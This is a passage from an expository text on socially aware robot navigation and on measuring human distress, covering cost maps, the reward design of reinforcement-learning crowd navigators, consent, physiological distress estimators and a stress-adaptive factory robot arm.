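### Cost maps around a person

The simplest way to use a zone is as a hard constraint, where the planner draws a circle around each person and keeps the robot out of it. More often, planners use a cost map. The planner divides the floor into small squares and gives each one a number, which is highest beside a person and falls with distance. It then looks for the route with the lowest total. The robot goes around people where there is room and passes closer where the detour would be long.

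Distance alone misses some of what bothers people about a moving robot. In *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner* (2007), Sisbot and others argue that a path should be socially acceptable and easy to read as well as safe, and their planner takes account of what a person can see. It uses three kinds of cost:

| Cost | Where it is high | What it discourages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Close to the person | Crowding her |
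| Visibility | Outside her field of view, above all behind her | Moving where she can't watch the robot |
| Hidden places | Behind walls and furniture, more so near her | Appearing suddenly |

A robot that comes out from behind a cupboard two metres away may startle someone without entering her personal zone, and only the third cost covers that. But this kind of map assigns each square a cost regardless of how long the robot stays there, so a robot that parks beside an armchair for an hour incurs the same cost as one that rolls past.

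Kirby and others (2009) used a lopsided cost shape, which extends further in front of a walking person than behind. In its basic form, with x measured forwards from the person and y sideways, the cost is:

> cost = e^(−x² ÷ 2a² − y² ÷ 2b²)

The width a is larger ahead of the person than behind, because someone walking forwards will soon need the floor ahead of her. With invented widths of 1.2 metres ahead, 0.8 to the side and 0.6 behind, the penalty for a robot one metre away is 0.71 in front, 0.46 at the side and 0.25 at the back. Kirby and others also added a penalty on one side of the person so that the robot keeps to the right in corridors, as Americans do.

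That shape gives the space behind a person the lowest cost, while the visibility cost gives it one of the highest. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human when Passed by a Robot* reports two studies in which a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot passed people on different sides and at different distances, and the participants rated their comfort. Comfort rose with distance, but people were less comfortable when the robot passed behind them than in front, especially when it was humanoid. These results favour a higher cost behind people who are standing still. The forward-leaning shape still makes sense for people who are walking, because the robot might block their path, so a planner needs to distinguish between the two.

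### A learner that pays for each quarter of a second

Someone has to design the shape of a cost map. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes only a reward (a cost with the sign reversed), and the software learns by trial and error in simulation which movements earn the most reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, trained a robot this way to cross a crowd. The software first imitated 3,000 runs by ORCA, an older, hand-written collision-avoidance method, and then practised for another 10,000 runs. At each step it chose among 80 combinations of speed and direction.

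Chen and colleagues took the form of their reward from earlier work. It depends on d, the gap between the robot and the nearest person, and the four cases apply in this order:

> −0.25 if the robot hits somebody
> −0.1 + d ÷ 2 if d is less than 0.2 metres
> 1 if the robot reaches its goal
> 0 otherwise

When the robot is almost touching a person, each step adds a penalty of 0.1, so three steps add 0.3, which is more than the penalty for hitting the person. Based on these penalties alone, a robot stuck beside someone should hit the person rather than stay there.

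Two things stop the learner from doing so. A collision ends the run, so the robot also loses the reward for reaching its goal. And the closeness penalty is smaller in *RelationalGraphLearning*, the lead author's later public code, which includes a version of the same learner. That code multiplies the penalty by the length of a step, a quarter of a second, so at zero distance it falls to 0.025 and takes ten steps to equal the collision penalty.

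The smaller penalty changes what the robot should do. The learner discounts later rewards by 10% for each second of delay, given a preferred speed of 1 m/s. Five seconds from the goal, the goal is therefore worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. These are the total scores for four courses of action from that point:

| Course of action | Penalty as published | Penalty in the later code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait one second, then go on with a clear path | 0.53 | 0.53 |
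| Go now, passing 10 cm from someone for one second | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Go now, almost touching someone all the way | −0.98 | 0.20 |
| Hit someone at once | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With the published penalty, the robot does best by waiting, and ramming a person scores better than brushing against them for the full five seconds. With the penalty in the code, hitting someone is the worst choice, but the robot no longer waits. It squeezes past at ten centimetres because a second of its time now counts slightly more than a second of the person's discomfort. Someone predicting the robot's behaviour from the published formula could therefore get it wrong.

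The collision penalty also looks weak when compared with the penalty for waiting. At the same point, the robot loses 0.84 in a collision (the 0.25 penalty plus the lost 0.59) and 0.06 by waiting a second, so it gains by going ahead whenever its chance of hitting someone is below about 7%. In the boiling-water example, one second was worth a one-in-a-million chance of a serious injury. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the simulation counts a brushed sleeve and a broken hip as the same event, which is itself a reason not to use this reward as a measure of harm. Its numbers suit a learning exercise with simulated people, and nobody derived them from injuries or complaints.

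### The planner that never intruded came last

Chen and colleagues tested their learner on 500 simulated crossings. The simulated people started on a circle with a radius of four metres, walked to the opposite side, and avoided both the robot and one another.

| Planner | Collisions | Time within 0.2 m | Seconds to goal | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORCA, with a 10 cm margin | 0% | 0% | 12.29 | 0.284 |
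| CADRL, an earlier learner | 3% | 10% | 10.82 | 0.291 |
| Chen and colleagues' full version | 0% | 3% | 10.59 | 0.334 |

ORCA never hit anyone or came too close, but it received the lowest reward. Another planner scored higher, despite colliding in 3% of its runs and spending a tenth of its time too near somebody, because it was about a second and a half faster. Chen and colleagues describe ORCA's behaviour as short-sighted and conservative, but someone sharing a corridor with the robot might prefer it.

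ORCA also avoided collisions partly because the simulated people were running ORCA too and helped avoid them. When Chen and colleagues made the robot invisible to the crowd, ORCA hit someone in 57% of the runs. Their own learner had no collisions in that test, but they had switched off the closeness penalty for it, so the result covers only collisions.

The limit of 0.2 metres is still in use, although it is less than half the depth of Hall's intimate zone. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) keeps this limit, the goal reward of 1 and the collision penalty of 0.25, but when it evaluates the trained robot, it counts discomfort whenever the robot comes within 0.5 metres of a person. The robot therefore scores worse for being between 0.2 and 0.5 metres away, even though training gave it no direct reason to avoid that range.

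### How much distance people want

In experiments on preferred distance, a robot usually drives towards a participant who says when to stop, or the participant walks up to the robot. *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction* (Takayama and Pantofaru, 2009) used both methods with 30 people. Those who had experience of robots or had owned pets accepted a smaller distance. When the robot's head pointed at the participants' faces instead of their legs, women wanted more distance and men wanted less.

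Mumm and Mutlu (2011) varied a robot's gaze and likeability. People who disliked the robot stood further away when it looked at them more, but its gaze did not affect how far away people stood if they liked it. Other experiments have found that distance also depends on the robot's height, the person's personality, and whether the robot or the person approaches.

Averaging these findings into one recommended distance is difficult. For their meta-analysis of how much distance people keep from robots, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had to get some of the data by email or estimate them from the original articles' figures and text, according to the notes to their data. A designer who uses a pooled average should therefore not put much trust in the second decimal place. Researchers have also studied the setting less than the people and the robots, as Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues point out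 in *Personal Space in Human-Robot Interaction at Work*. They designed a preregistered experiment with 72 participants to test whether room size and working memory load affect the distance a person finds comfortable.

This variation makes any fixed radius a poor fit for most people. Suppose, with invented figures, that preferred distances follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 metres and a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. A robot that passes at 0.2 metres satisfies about one person in 20, and one that passes at 0.6 metres satisfies half. To satisfy 19 out of 20, the robot has to stay one metre away. That is 40 centimetres more than the typical person prefers, and in a narrow corridor the robot may not be able to pass at all.

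Several recent robots that learn to navigate vary the radius from person to person. In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024), the robot keeps 0.2 metres from a perfectly predictable pedestrian and more from one who deviates from the expected path. It also adds up the penalties for everyone it crowds. Chen and colleagues' reward counts only the nearest person, so the robot gets the same penalty for squeezing between two people as for passing one.

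*EmoBipedNav* (2025) sets a two-legged robot's distance from a pedestrian by the pedestrian's emotion: 0.2 metres if happy, 0.35 if neutral and 0.5 if negative. This assumes the robot can recognise the emotion, and even the largest distance is barely outside the intimate zone. A heavier penalty of 0.6 for entering somebody's discomfort zone reduced the number of intrusions but made the robot slower, so the researchers adjusted the weights by hand to reach a combination they describe as feasible and suboptimal.

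Distance may be the wrong quantity to penalise. *SocNavGym* (2023), a simulator for training such robots, includes the usual distance penalty, but the accompanying paper argues that it is a poor measure of discomfort because it leaves out the social situation. The paper's alternative is a score learned from people's opinions of whole scenes. In one scene the paper maps, both scores form a circle around the person, but the learned one doesn't rise linearly as the robot gets nearer. Other researchers have made the penalty depend on relative velocity, so that a robot heading straight for someone is penalised more than one moving away. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (August 2026) introduced a reward informed by proxemics, the study of interpersonal distance that Hall founded 60 years earlier.

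These systems are hard to compare because the designers of each one scored it with their own metrics. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, propose common metrics and eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding of other agents, proactivity and responsiveness to context. They stress that a fair evaluation has to include how people perceive the robot's behaviour. Counting the seconds a robot spends within 0.2 metres of a person measures a small part of comfort and perhaps some politeness, but it misses other problems, such as a robot that blocks the only door while keeping its distance.

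### When every route is too close

A cautious robot in a dense crowd may find no acceptable path and stop. The Munich car planner's flexible risk limit was partly a way to avoid this "freezing robot problem", which Trautman and Krause analysed in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). Planners then commonly predicted where each person would go and looked for a route through the remaining space. Predictions become less certain the further ahead they are made. Someone walking at 1.3 m/s could be anywhere in a circle of 21 square metres after two seconds, and a few such circles fill a room.

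Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction wouldn't be enough. Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone would walk in its absence might find no gap wide enough for it in a dense crowd. People get through such crowds because others make room for them. A planner that treats pedestrians as obstacles with fixed paths doesn't account for this.

Personal space makes the problem worse, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose people stand at random on a large floor, that each person and the robot is 0.6 metres wide, and that a hard constraint keeps the robot a set distance from everyone. This is the share of the floor on which the robot may be:

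| Required gap | One person per 4 m² | One person per m² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 m, the learner's limit | 60% | 13% |
| 0.45 m, Hall's intimate zone | 42% | 3% |
| 1.2 m, Hall's personal zone | 8% | 0.004% |

At the higher density, a robot that stays out of people's personal zones has almost nowhere to stand, let alone a connected route. If space violations have a finite weight, the robot can still get through by entering those zones and incurring a penalty. People on a crowded train similarly tolerate distances they would resent on an empty one.

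Trautman and Krause proposed planning the robot's path and everyone else's together, so that the plan accounts for people giving way a little to the robot, as it does to them. In a later study, Trautman and others tested this in 488 runs through real crowds. With nearly one person per square metre, their planner did about as well as a human operator with a remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This suggests that the standard approach's caution did not make it safer, since a robot that halts or hesitates in a moving crowd becomes an obstacle.

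Chen and colleagues object that joint planning copes badly with people who behave unpredictably and takes too much computation in dense crowds. A trained learner does most of its computing beforehand. But the later code's default setting puts five people in a circle of about 50 square metres, a tenth of the density in the crowd experiments, though they come closer together when they meet in the middle. Success in that setting is weak evidence that a robot could handle a station at rush hour.

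Neither approach accounts for the burden that cooperation puts on people. If the robot expects people to step aside, its plan relies on them doing so, but its objective includes no penalty for it. A commuter who steps aside loses half a second, but a man with a walking frame may be unable to move in time, and a robot that has learned that people usually yield will detect this late. A designer could add a small penalty for each change that the robot forces on somebody else's path, and a larger one for people who move with difficulty. The robot would then hang back more often, and in a dense enough crowd it would be close to freezing again.

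### Whether closeness is a harm

All these systems penalize closeness, but none specifies why closeness is bad. One possible reason is that it is a proxy for distress, which a robot can't measure directly. The penalty is then justified to the extent that closeness predicts distress, and a robot that could reliably detect fear could drop it. On this view, the boiling-water table counted distress twice when it gave plan A a penalty of 0.2 for distress and another 0.2 for the space violation. Without the second penalty, plan A's total falls from 0.702 to 0.502, which is still higher than plan B's 0.441, so plan B remains the better choice.

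The sleeping man is a hard case for this view. Many people would object to a robot standing ten centimetres from his face for a minute, even if he never found out, just as they would object to a stranger doing the same. That suggests space violations are bad in themselves. Yet a robot that helps the same man out of bed comes even closer and wrongs nobody. If closeness itself were a harm, the benefits of helping him would have to outweigh it, and people don't think about a nurse's help that way.

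In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) argue that research on human-robot interaction has neglected consent. They point to the finding that people prefer robots to approach from the front. That preference can't hold in every situation, because a person about to be hit by a car would surely accept a push from behind. They borrow their categories from the law of intentional torts, which deals with deliberate wrongs such as battery and false imprisonment. Under that law, consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible.

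Actual consent is a person's real willingness, whether she states it or shows it, for example by holding out her arms so someone can take her coat. Apparent consent exists when she isn't willing but the other party reasonably believes she is, as when someone shakes the hand of a person who privately hates being touched. Presumed consent exists when nobody has asked her but she would have agreed, as when someone pushes her out of the path of a car. Constructive consent is rare and exists when the law overrides an actual refusal, as when a police officer keeps a driver at the scene of an accident. Sarathy and colleagues add reluctant consent, which may satisfy a court but should still make a considerate robot look for an alternative.

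Consent explains the cases better than the other two accounts, but it is hard to apply in a corridor. A robot can't ask 40 strangers for permission to pass, and Sarathy and colleagues accept that seeking approval for every movement would itself be a burden. Apparent consent could cover ordinary passing distances in a public place. It is a weaker justification in a care home, where residents can't easily leave and some have dementia and may lack the capacity to consent. The robot's buyer also can't consent on behalf of visitors, which is one reason Sarathy and colleagues reject treating consent as a user preference.

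A person's refusal also doesn't work like a weighted penalty. In the boiling-water table, a space violation adds a penalty of 0.2 and each second adds 0.01, so the robot will intrude if that saves more than 20 seconds. That may be reasonable when the resident has said nothing. But if she has told the robot to stay away from her chair, it should stay away, however much time it would save by coming closer.

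Strict priority works better for a resident's refusal to let the robot into an area than for the risk of death, on which two plans almost never tie. While she stays in her chair, a route either enters the closed area or doesn't, so most routes will tie. The planner can rank her refusal above time and convenience, then use the remaining costs to choose among the routes that respect it. To let the robot break her rule when she is choking, the designer would rank a large enough reduction in the risk of death or serious injury above her refusal.

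For people who have neither agreed nor refused, the robot still needs a penalty for coming too close, as a proxy for distress. The hardest people to classify are those who object without saying so. A resident who shifts her chair back as the robot approaches may be refusing or making room for it, and a distance sensor records the same movement either way.

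## Measuring whether a robot distresses someone

Researchers need to measure distress itself to find out how well closeness predicts it. They can ask people how they felt, record their physiological responses, read their faces and voices, or watch whether they back away. These measures often give conflicting results, as researchers in Vancouver found in a robot experiment about twenty years ago.

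### Thirty-six people in front of a robot arm

In *Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2005 doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, Kulić tested how 36 people aged 19 to 56, with an average age of 29, reacted to a laboratory robot arm. Kulić and Croft add in *Safe motion planning for human-robot interaction* that about half came from the university and that 17 had little or no familiarity with robots. In *Physiological and subjective responses to articulated robot motion* (2007), they describe the trial as the first, to their knowledge, to measure emotional responses to a physical, human-scale robot in a group large enough for statistical analysis.

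Each person sat facing the arm while it made 12 movements in random order. In some it reached straight towards the person and drew back. In others it moved to a point at the side, as if to pick something up, and then to a point close in front of them. Kulić planned both kinds of movement with two planners. The conventional planner pulled the arm towards its goal and pushed it away from obstacles. The "safe" planner also kept the bulk of the arm away from the person and folded it to reduce its inertia, so that an accidental blow would be softer. The arm followed each path at three speeds. The fast movements took between 4 and 10 seconds and the slow ones between 20 and 65.

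After each robot movement, people rated their anxiety, calm and surprise from 1 to 5. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Other sensors recorded heartbeat and the activity of the corrugator, the muscle that pulls the eyebrows together in a frown.

Speed had by far the largest effect on the ratings. It accounted for about 42% of the variation in reported anxiety, while the choice of planner accounted for about 1%. Kulić's variance figures imply that the safe planner lowered anxiety by 0.3 points on average on the five-point scale, and it made no difference at the slow speed. A designer who wants a calmer user should therefore slow the arm down before changing how it plans its path.

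The body signals were much less consistent. Skin conductance responded to the robot in all 36 people. In ten of them, the heart slowed when the arm began to move, which is a normal sign of paying attention, but it slowed no more for an alarming movement than for a gentle one. In three people the heart sped up, and more so when the arm moved faster. The frowning muscle barely changed while the arm was moving, even in people who reported high anxiety. It became active afterwards, while they were thinking about how to answer the questions. Earlier research with unpleasant pictures found the expected frown in more than 80% of people, so a measure that works for pictures may not work for robots.

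### What the estimator got right

Psychologists often describe an emotion by its arousal (how strong it is) and its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is). Distress is unpleasant and usually strong, so a robot needs to estimate both. Kulić wrote 17 rules for doing this from the signals, such as "if skin conductance is high, arousal is high". The software treats a reading near the boundary between medium and high as partly each, and combines the results of the rules that apply. Kulić took the rules from published psychology research and did not fit them to her participants.

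She did adjust for how strongly each person sweats:

> scaled response = change in skin conductance ÷ that person's maximum

This works best when an earlier session has established the maximum. For a stranger, the software can estimate it by multiplying the highest reading at rest by 2.3 and adding 0.2.

To check the estimates, Kulić took the strongest of each person's anxiety, surprise and lack of calm as their reported arousal. These are the results for all 432 movements:

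| | Reported low | Reported medium | Reported high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated low | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Estimated medium | 80 | 125 | 45 |
| Estimated high | 20 | 54 | 101 |

The software's estimate of arousal matched the person's report 53% of the time, compared with 42% for answering "medium" every time. Of the 146 movements that people reported as highly arousing, the software rated 101 (69%) as high and the rest as medium. When it rated a movement as high, the person agreed 58% of the time. It almost never recognised low arousal, because a moving robot attracts attention and makes people sweat a little even when they feel at ease.

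The estimated arousal had a correlation of 0.54 with reported anxiety (1 would be a perfect match and 0 none), but the arm's speed alone had a correlation of 0.64. The robot already had its speed data, so it could have predicted people's anxiety better without attaching sensors to them. Holding speed constant with the standard formula for partial correlation reduces the estimator's correlation with anxiety from 0.54 to about 0.19, so the sensors picked up only a little about the individual.

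The estimator failed more badly on valence, which it estimated mainly from the frowning muscle. That muscle hardly moved, so the estimator could detect a reaction but could not distinguish fear from delight.

### Trying it on new people

A few years later, Zoghbi, Kulić and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation of Affective State Estimations*, tested the estimator on 26 more people with the same model of arm. This time, people also used a modified joystick to report their feelings while the arm was moving. They pushed it forwards for pleasant feelings or pulled it back for unpleasant ones, and squeezed it harder for stronger feelings.

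The estimated arousal had almost no correlation (0.04) with how hard people squeezed. Its correlations with reported anxiety and calm were about 0.17 in size and could easily have arisen by chance. Only its correlation with surprise, at 0.23, was statistically significant. The new trial used only medium and fast movements, and a narrower range of experiences tends to lower correlations. But this can't fully explain the weak correlations, because the correlation between speed and reported anxiety was still 0.59.

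The two reports each person gave also agreed only loosely. How hard someone squeezed had a correlation of 0.40 with the anxiety they reported a few seconds later, so no detector can be expected to match both reports closely.

Part of the problem may be that the rules use readings from only one moment. Skin conductance rises after a shock and then falls slowly, so the same reading can occur when a fright is beginning or when it is nearly over. *Affective state estimation for human-robot interaction* (2007) instead describes a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of readings. Kulić and Croft trained and validated it on the data from their 36 participants.

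*Human Affects Classification During Human-Robot Interaction*, a more recent paper, reports a higher accuracy of 89.04% for a neural network that classifies emotions from body signals in AFFECT-HRI, a dataset of encounters with robots. How informative such a figure is depends on how the researchers divide the data. If recordings from one person appear in both the training set and the test set, the network can learn how that person sweats. A fairer test is to train the software on everyone but one person and test it on that person. Schmidt and others did this in 2018 with WESAD, a dataset from wearable sensors on 15 people, and distinguished stress from other states with up to 93% accuracy. Their participants were stressed by giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic for several minutes in a laboratory. A robot that rolls past someone's armchair provokes a weaker reaction that lasts a few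 seconds, and the person may also be eating or getting up.

### How the measures compare

Questionnaires remain the usual standard. *Measuring the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety of robots* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2008) introduced Godspeed, the most common one in robotics. In its perceived-safety part, people rate themselves on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent (at rest) to surprised. These scales cover feelings, not danger. In a trial with 26 people, answers on the anxiety and agitation scales had a correlation of 0.84, so the second scale added little to the first.

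*Safe Spot* (2024), a study of how people react to four-legged robots, used a longer version that averages eight items into one score. An average for a whole session can hide a bad moment, so *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) asked people about five separate parts of each trial, in which a medical-evacuation robot approached them. They still answered from memory after each trial. Asking more often interrupts the encounter. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024) notes that questionnaires affect the interaction, which pushes researchers towards short forms with little detail.

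That study used heart and skin sensors to track stress while a person and a robot shared a space without any other interaction. Such encounters would probably make up most of the time people spend around a home robot, and nobody will fill in a questionnaire after each one. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), on robotic limbs worn as extra arms, uses skin conductance to measure the wearer's response as a limb comes close and questionnaires to record what the wearer thinks of it afterwards.

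| Measure | What it picks up | When it arrives | What else changes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire | Feelings the person remembers and will admit to | After the encounter | Politeness, liking for robots, forgetting |
| Handheld device | Feelings the person notices | During the encounter | Distraction, misunderstanding the controls |
| Skin conductance | Strength of a reaction | One to three seconds late | Novelty, heat, exertion, pleasure |
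| Heart rate | Attention or alarm, in some people | Within a few beats | Posture, fitness, movement, breathing |
| Face | Visible expressions | Under a second, if at all | Concentration, talking, sunlight |
| Voice | Alarm or strain in speech and cries | When the person makes a sound | Other conversations, illness, television |
| Movement | Startle and avoidance | Under a second for a flinch | Making room, stretching, leaving anyway |

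The delay in skin conductance matters for short movements. The fastest reach in Kulić's trial took 3.8 seconds, so the arm could be on its way back before the reading showed that its approach had alarmed anyone. The reading would then come too late to make that approach gentler, though designers can still use it to plan the next one.

A flinch arrives sooner and is easy to observe with a camera. Kulić's software discarded flinches because the muscles added false beats to the heart signal when people jerked their shoulders away from a fast movement. It ignored any sudden jump of more than 30 beats per minute. In a system with a camera, that jerk might be the most useful sign available. *Safe Spot* tracked each person's position ten times a second with a sensor on a waist belt, which records someone stepping back but may miss a flinch of the head or hands. Neither method helps with a person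 who freezes or can't get out of the chair.

Facial expressions are hard to interpret, though they are easy to film. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others concluded that people often don't scowl when angry, and scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. The frowns in Vancouver fit that pattern, since people frowned while working out which number to choose.

These errors matter less when researchers only want to compare two robots. They partly cancel out when averaged over 36 people, and Kulić's estimator found lower average arousal with the safe planner. Deciding whether one particular person is distressed right now requires a much better measure.

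### Why most alarms would be false

Outside the laboratory, distress is also rarer. Suppose that 2% of a home robot's encounters distress someone. Suppose too that the robot has a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, so that it raises an alarm in 80% of the distressing encounters and stays silent in 85% of the others. In 1,000 encounters:

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
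| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 16 | 147 | 163 |
| No alarm | 4 | 833 | 837 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 163 alarms, or about 10%, are correct. A robot with 50 encounters a day would raise about eight alarms, seven of them false. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 98.4%.

The same detector would appear far more reliable in an experiment like Kulić's, where people reported high arousal after about a third of the movements. At that rate, 73% of its alarms would be right. Kulić's own estimator had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 74% for high arousal. If it performed equally well in the home, only about 5% of its alarms would be right.

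Overall accuracy hides this problem. The detector in the table is right in 849 of 1,000 encounters, but one that never raised an alarm would be right in 980. An overall accuracy of 89% therefore doesn't show whether a detector would be useful where distress is rare.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on if the response takes little time or effort. Here, the alarm raises the chance of distress from 2% to about 10%, and its absence lowers the chance to about 0.5%. The boiling-water example gave distress a weight of 1 and each second a penalty of 0.01. With those weights, preventing the distress would justify up to about ten seconds of delay after an alarm, but only half a second without one. If the alarm comes too late to prevent most of the distress, it justifies a shorter delay. It does not justify calling a nurse, who would make nine wasted trips for every useful one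 and would soon stop coming.

### People who cannot tell a researcher how they feel

Every accuracy figure so far depends on people who could say how they felt. Infants can't do this, and someone with advanced dementia may forget a robot that frightened them before a researcher asks about it. Many people who don't speak can answer with pictures, a keyboard or a gesture, and researchers should offer these before relying on observation.

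Nurses have scales for patients who can't describe their pain. For young children, the FLACC scale gives 0 to 2 points each for the face, legs, activity, crying and consolability, meaning how easily someone can comfort the child. For people with advanced dementia, PAINAD scores breathing, vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and consolability in the same way. Both produce a total from 0 to 10. A camera can't complete either scale alone, because somebody has to try comforting the patient to score consolability.

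These scales are meant to measure pain, but they don't isolate it well. In a 2011 study of people with severe dementia, Jordan and others found that PAINAD often picked up emotional distress instead. That was an error in measuring pain, but it makes the scale more useful for studying whether robots distress people. Finding the cause of the distress is harder, because a resident may moan from hip pain whether or not a robot is in the room. Staff could score her before the robot arrives, during its visit and after it leaves, and compare those scores with scores from days when a person brings the coffee instead.

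A shared scale is also limited because people show distress in different ways. Rocking back and forth, for example, can be a sign of distress in one person and happiness in another. Clinicians in England developed the Disability Distress Assessment Tool (DisDAT) for people with severe communication difficulties. Carers use it to describe how a particular person looks, sounds and moves when content and when distressed, rather than to produce a score. A robot could use such a profile in place of a general model of how people show distress. The profile depends on how well the carer knows the person, so it helps least with a new resident or in a home where staff change often.

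Robots can measure body signals such as pulse in people who can't rate their own feelings, but nobody can check the resulting estimates of distress. Kulić could count her estimator's mistakes only because her participants rated their own feelings. Using the same software on a 90-year-old with dementia assumes that her skin and heart respond to fear as a healthy adult's do, but beta blockers slow the heart and some common medicines reduce sweating. The estimator had trouble even with a second group of healthy adults.

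Missing measurements can also distort the robot's choices. Suppose it can pass either of two residents, one who complains when it startles her and one who never reacts visibly. If the software treats a lack of complaints as a lack of distress, the robot will learn to pass the quiet resident every time. A designer can prevent this by assuming, until there is better evidence, that people who can't report distress feel it at least as often as those who can.

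### Whether one person's fright equals another's

Even a perfect record of when people are distressed would not show how bad the distress is for each of them. A cost function adds different people's distress together, so it needs a common unit, which questionnaires don't provide. If two residents both circle 4 for anxiety, one may have felt uneasy and the other terrified.

Zoghbi and colleagues describe a man who reported high anxiety, agitation and surprise in the questionnaire but pleasant feelings on the joystick. When they asked why, he said he enjoyed being surprised and agitated by the robot. A woman who had said beforehand that she really liked robots was visibly startled, yet reported being relaxed and calm. The researchers thought she seemed to have decided in advance to like the robot. A robot that relied on anxiety ratings would avoid the man and keep startling the woman, but if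 it relied only on visible reactions, it would stop startling her. The joystick is probably the best guide to the man's feelings, since he could explain his answer. It is less clear whether to believe the woman's report or her visible reaction.

Zoghbi and colleagues conclude that both the estimator and the reporting device need adjusting to each individual. This helps a robot recognise when someone is more upset than usual, but makes comparing people harder. Kulić's formula divides each response by the person's own maximum, so someone whose strongest reaction to the robot was mild unease gets the same maximum score of 1 as someone who thought it was about to hit him. Using raw skin conductance doesn't solve this, because it depends heavily on each person's skin and sweat glands.

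Economists have argued for much longer than roboticists about whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's. In 1932, Lionel Robbins maintained that no observation could test which was greater, and that any exchange rate between them was a value judgement. One reply is that people make such comparisons all the time and often agree. Almost anyone would say that a child screaming in terror is worse off than a man who raises an eyebrow. This reply supports comparisons between very different levels of distress better than comparisons between similar ones, and a robot's software still has to turn the judgement into a number.

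Designers can make many decisions without a number that compares one person's distress with another's. If a slower approach makes every resident calmer and adds little time, it is better for all of them. A choice between two routes past the same person involves only her own reactions.

When a decision does depend on how bad the distress is, a very rough figure may be enough. In the boiling-water table, plan A carried a 0.2 chance of distress, plan B a 0.05 chance and plan C none. Suppose the designer drops the separate penalty for closeness, to avoid counting the same harm twice, and leaves the weight on distress open as w. The totals are then:

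> plan A = 0.302 + 0.2w
> plan B = 0.391 + 0.05w
> plan C = 6.0

Plan B, the detour, has the lowest total for any w between about 0.6 and 112. If the designer sets the weight at 1, as in the table, the detour is still the best plan even if the resident's distress is really a hundred times worse. There is less room for error in the other direction, because the direct route is better if the true weight is below about 0.6.

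This tolerance disappears when the robot has to decide whom to disturb. Suppose one route has a 20% chance of frightening Anna, another has a 10% chance of frightening Ben, and the routes are otherwise equal. The robot should pass Ben unless a fright is more than twice as bad for him as for her, and no questionnaire or sensor can compare two people that precisely. The designer can count every fright equally for fairness, which sends the robot past Ben every time. Ben may reasonably object to this, and the designer could then have the robot alternate between the routes, although this would cause more frights in total.

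## A factory robot that adapts to a worker's stress

Despite these problems, some designers let an estimate of stress control a robot. A factory is the easiest place to try this, because one person stands beside one machine and the robot never has to choose whom to disturb. *PRO-MIND* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2024; final version published 2025) describes a robot arm that changes its distance, path and pace according to what a camera and a heart monitor record about the worker next to it. The system's first version, from 2022, changed only the arm's speed and did not account for the worker's position.

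### Two distances and fifteen timings

The camera faces the worker and tracks her body and the direction of her head. From the head direction, the software calculates her attention to the robot, which is 1 when she faces its gripper and 0 when she looks well away. It also gives her a score from 0 to 1 for mental effort. The score rises if she glances at the robot often, spends most of her time on her own task, or keeps returning to instructions she has already read. The two numbers set two distances:

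> stopping distance = 0.40 m − 0.15 m × attention
> comfort distance = 0.40 m + 0.60 m × mental effort

The arm adjusts its path to stay outside the comfort distance. If it comes inside the stopping distance, it stops unless it is moving in a direction at least 60 degrees away from the worker. For a worker whose attention and mental effort are both 0.5, the comfort distance is 0.70 metres and the stopping distance is about 0.33 metres. The stopping distance is a hard constraint, but unusually, its size depends on an estimate of where the worker is looking.

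The software measures both distances from the centre of a box drawn around the worker's body. When Lagomarsino and colleagues compared their method with another, they assumed that the edge of this box was 0.25 metres from its centre. On that assumption, the gripper can reach the edge of the box when the stopping distance is at its shortest, which is also 0.25 metres.

The arm adjusts its speed to the worker's heartbeat. The software first calculates 15 timings for the same path, from fastest to slowest. The slowest is also the smoothest because it has the least jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The arm starts with the eighth timing. A chest strap then supplies the average time between heartbeats for every 30 seconds of work. If that time falls by more than 0.02 seconds and is below the worker's resting value, the arm switches to a slower timing. A smaller fall usually changes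 nothing, but any rise makes the arm at least one step faster unless the reading is in the stressed range. The arm can also slow by one step if the camera shows the worker moving frantically or repeatedly touching her own face or body.

The arm trades time against smoothness, and the stress reading sets their relative weights, so stress has no weight of its own in this system. Lagomarsino and colleagues want as much output as possible without a dangerous rise in stress, so the arm also speeds up when the worker relaxes.

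Some limits are fixed whatever the sensors record. All 15 timings stay within the manufacturer's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, and the stopping distance never falls below 0.25 metres. Lagomarsino and colleagues leave ISO's contact limits and safety-certified sensors for future work.

### Sorting recycling with three robots

Twenty-four students and research staff from the Italian Institute of Technology, with an average age of 28, tried the system with a Franka Emika Panda arm. In the first trial, the robot adapted only its path. The worker and robot stamped ten boxes together, which took the robot 221.5 seconds on average, compared with 220.8 seconds when nobody was in the way.

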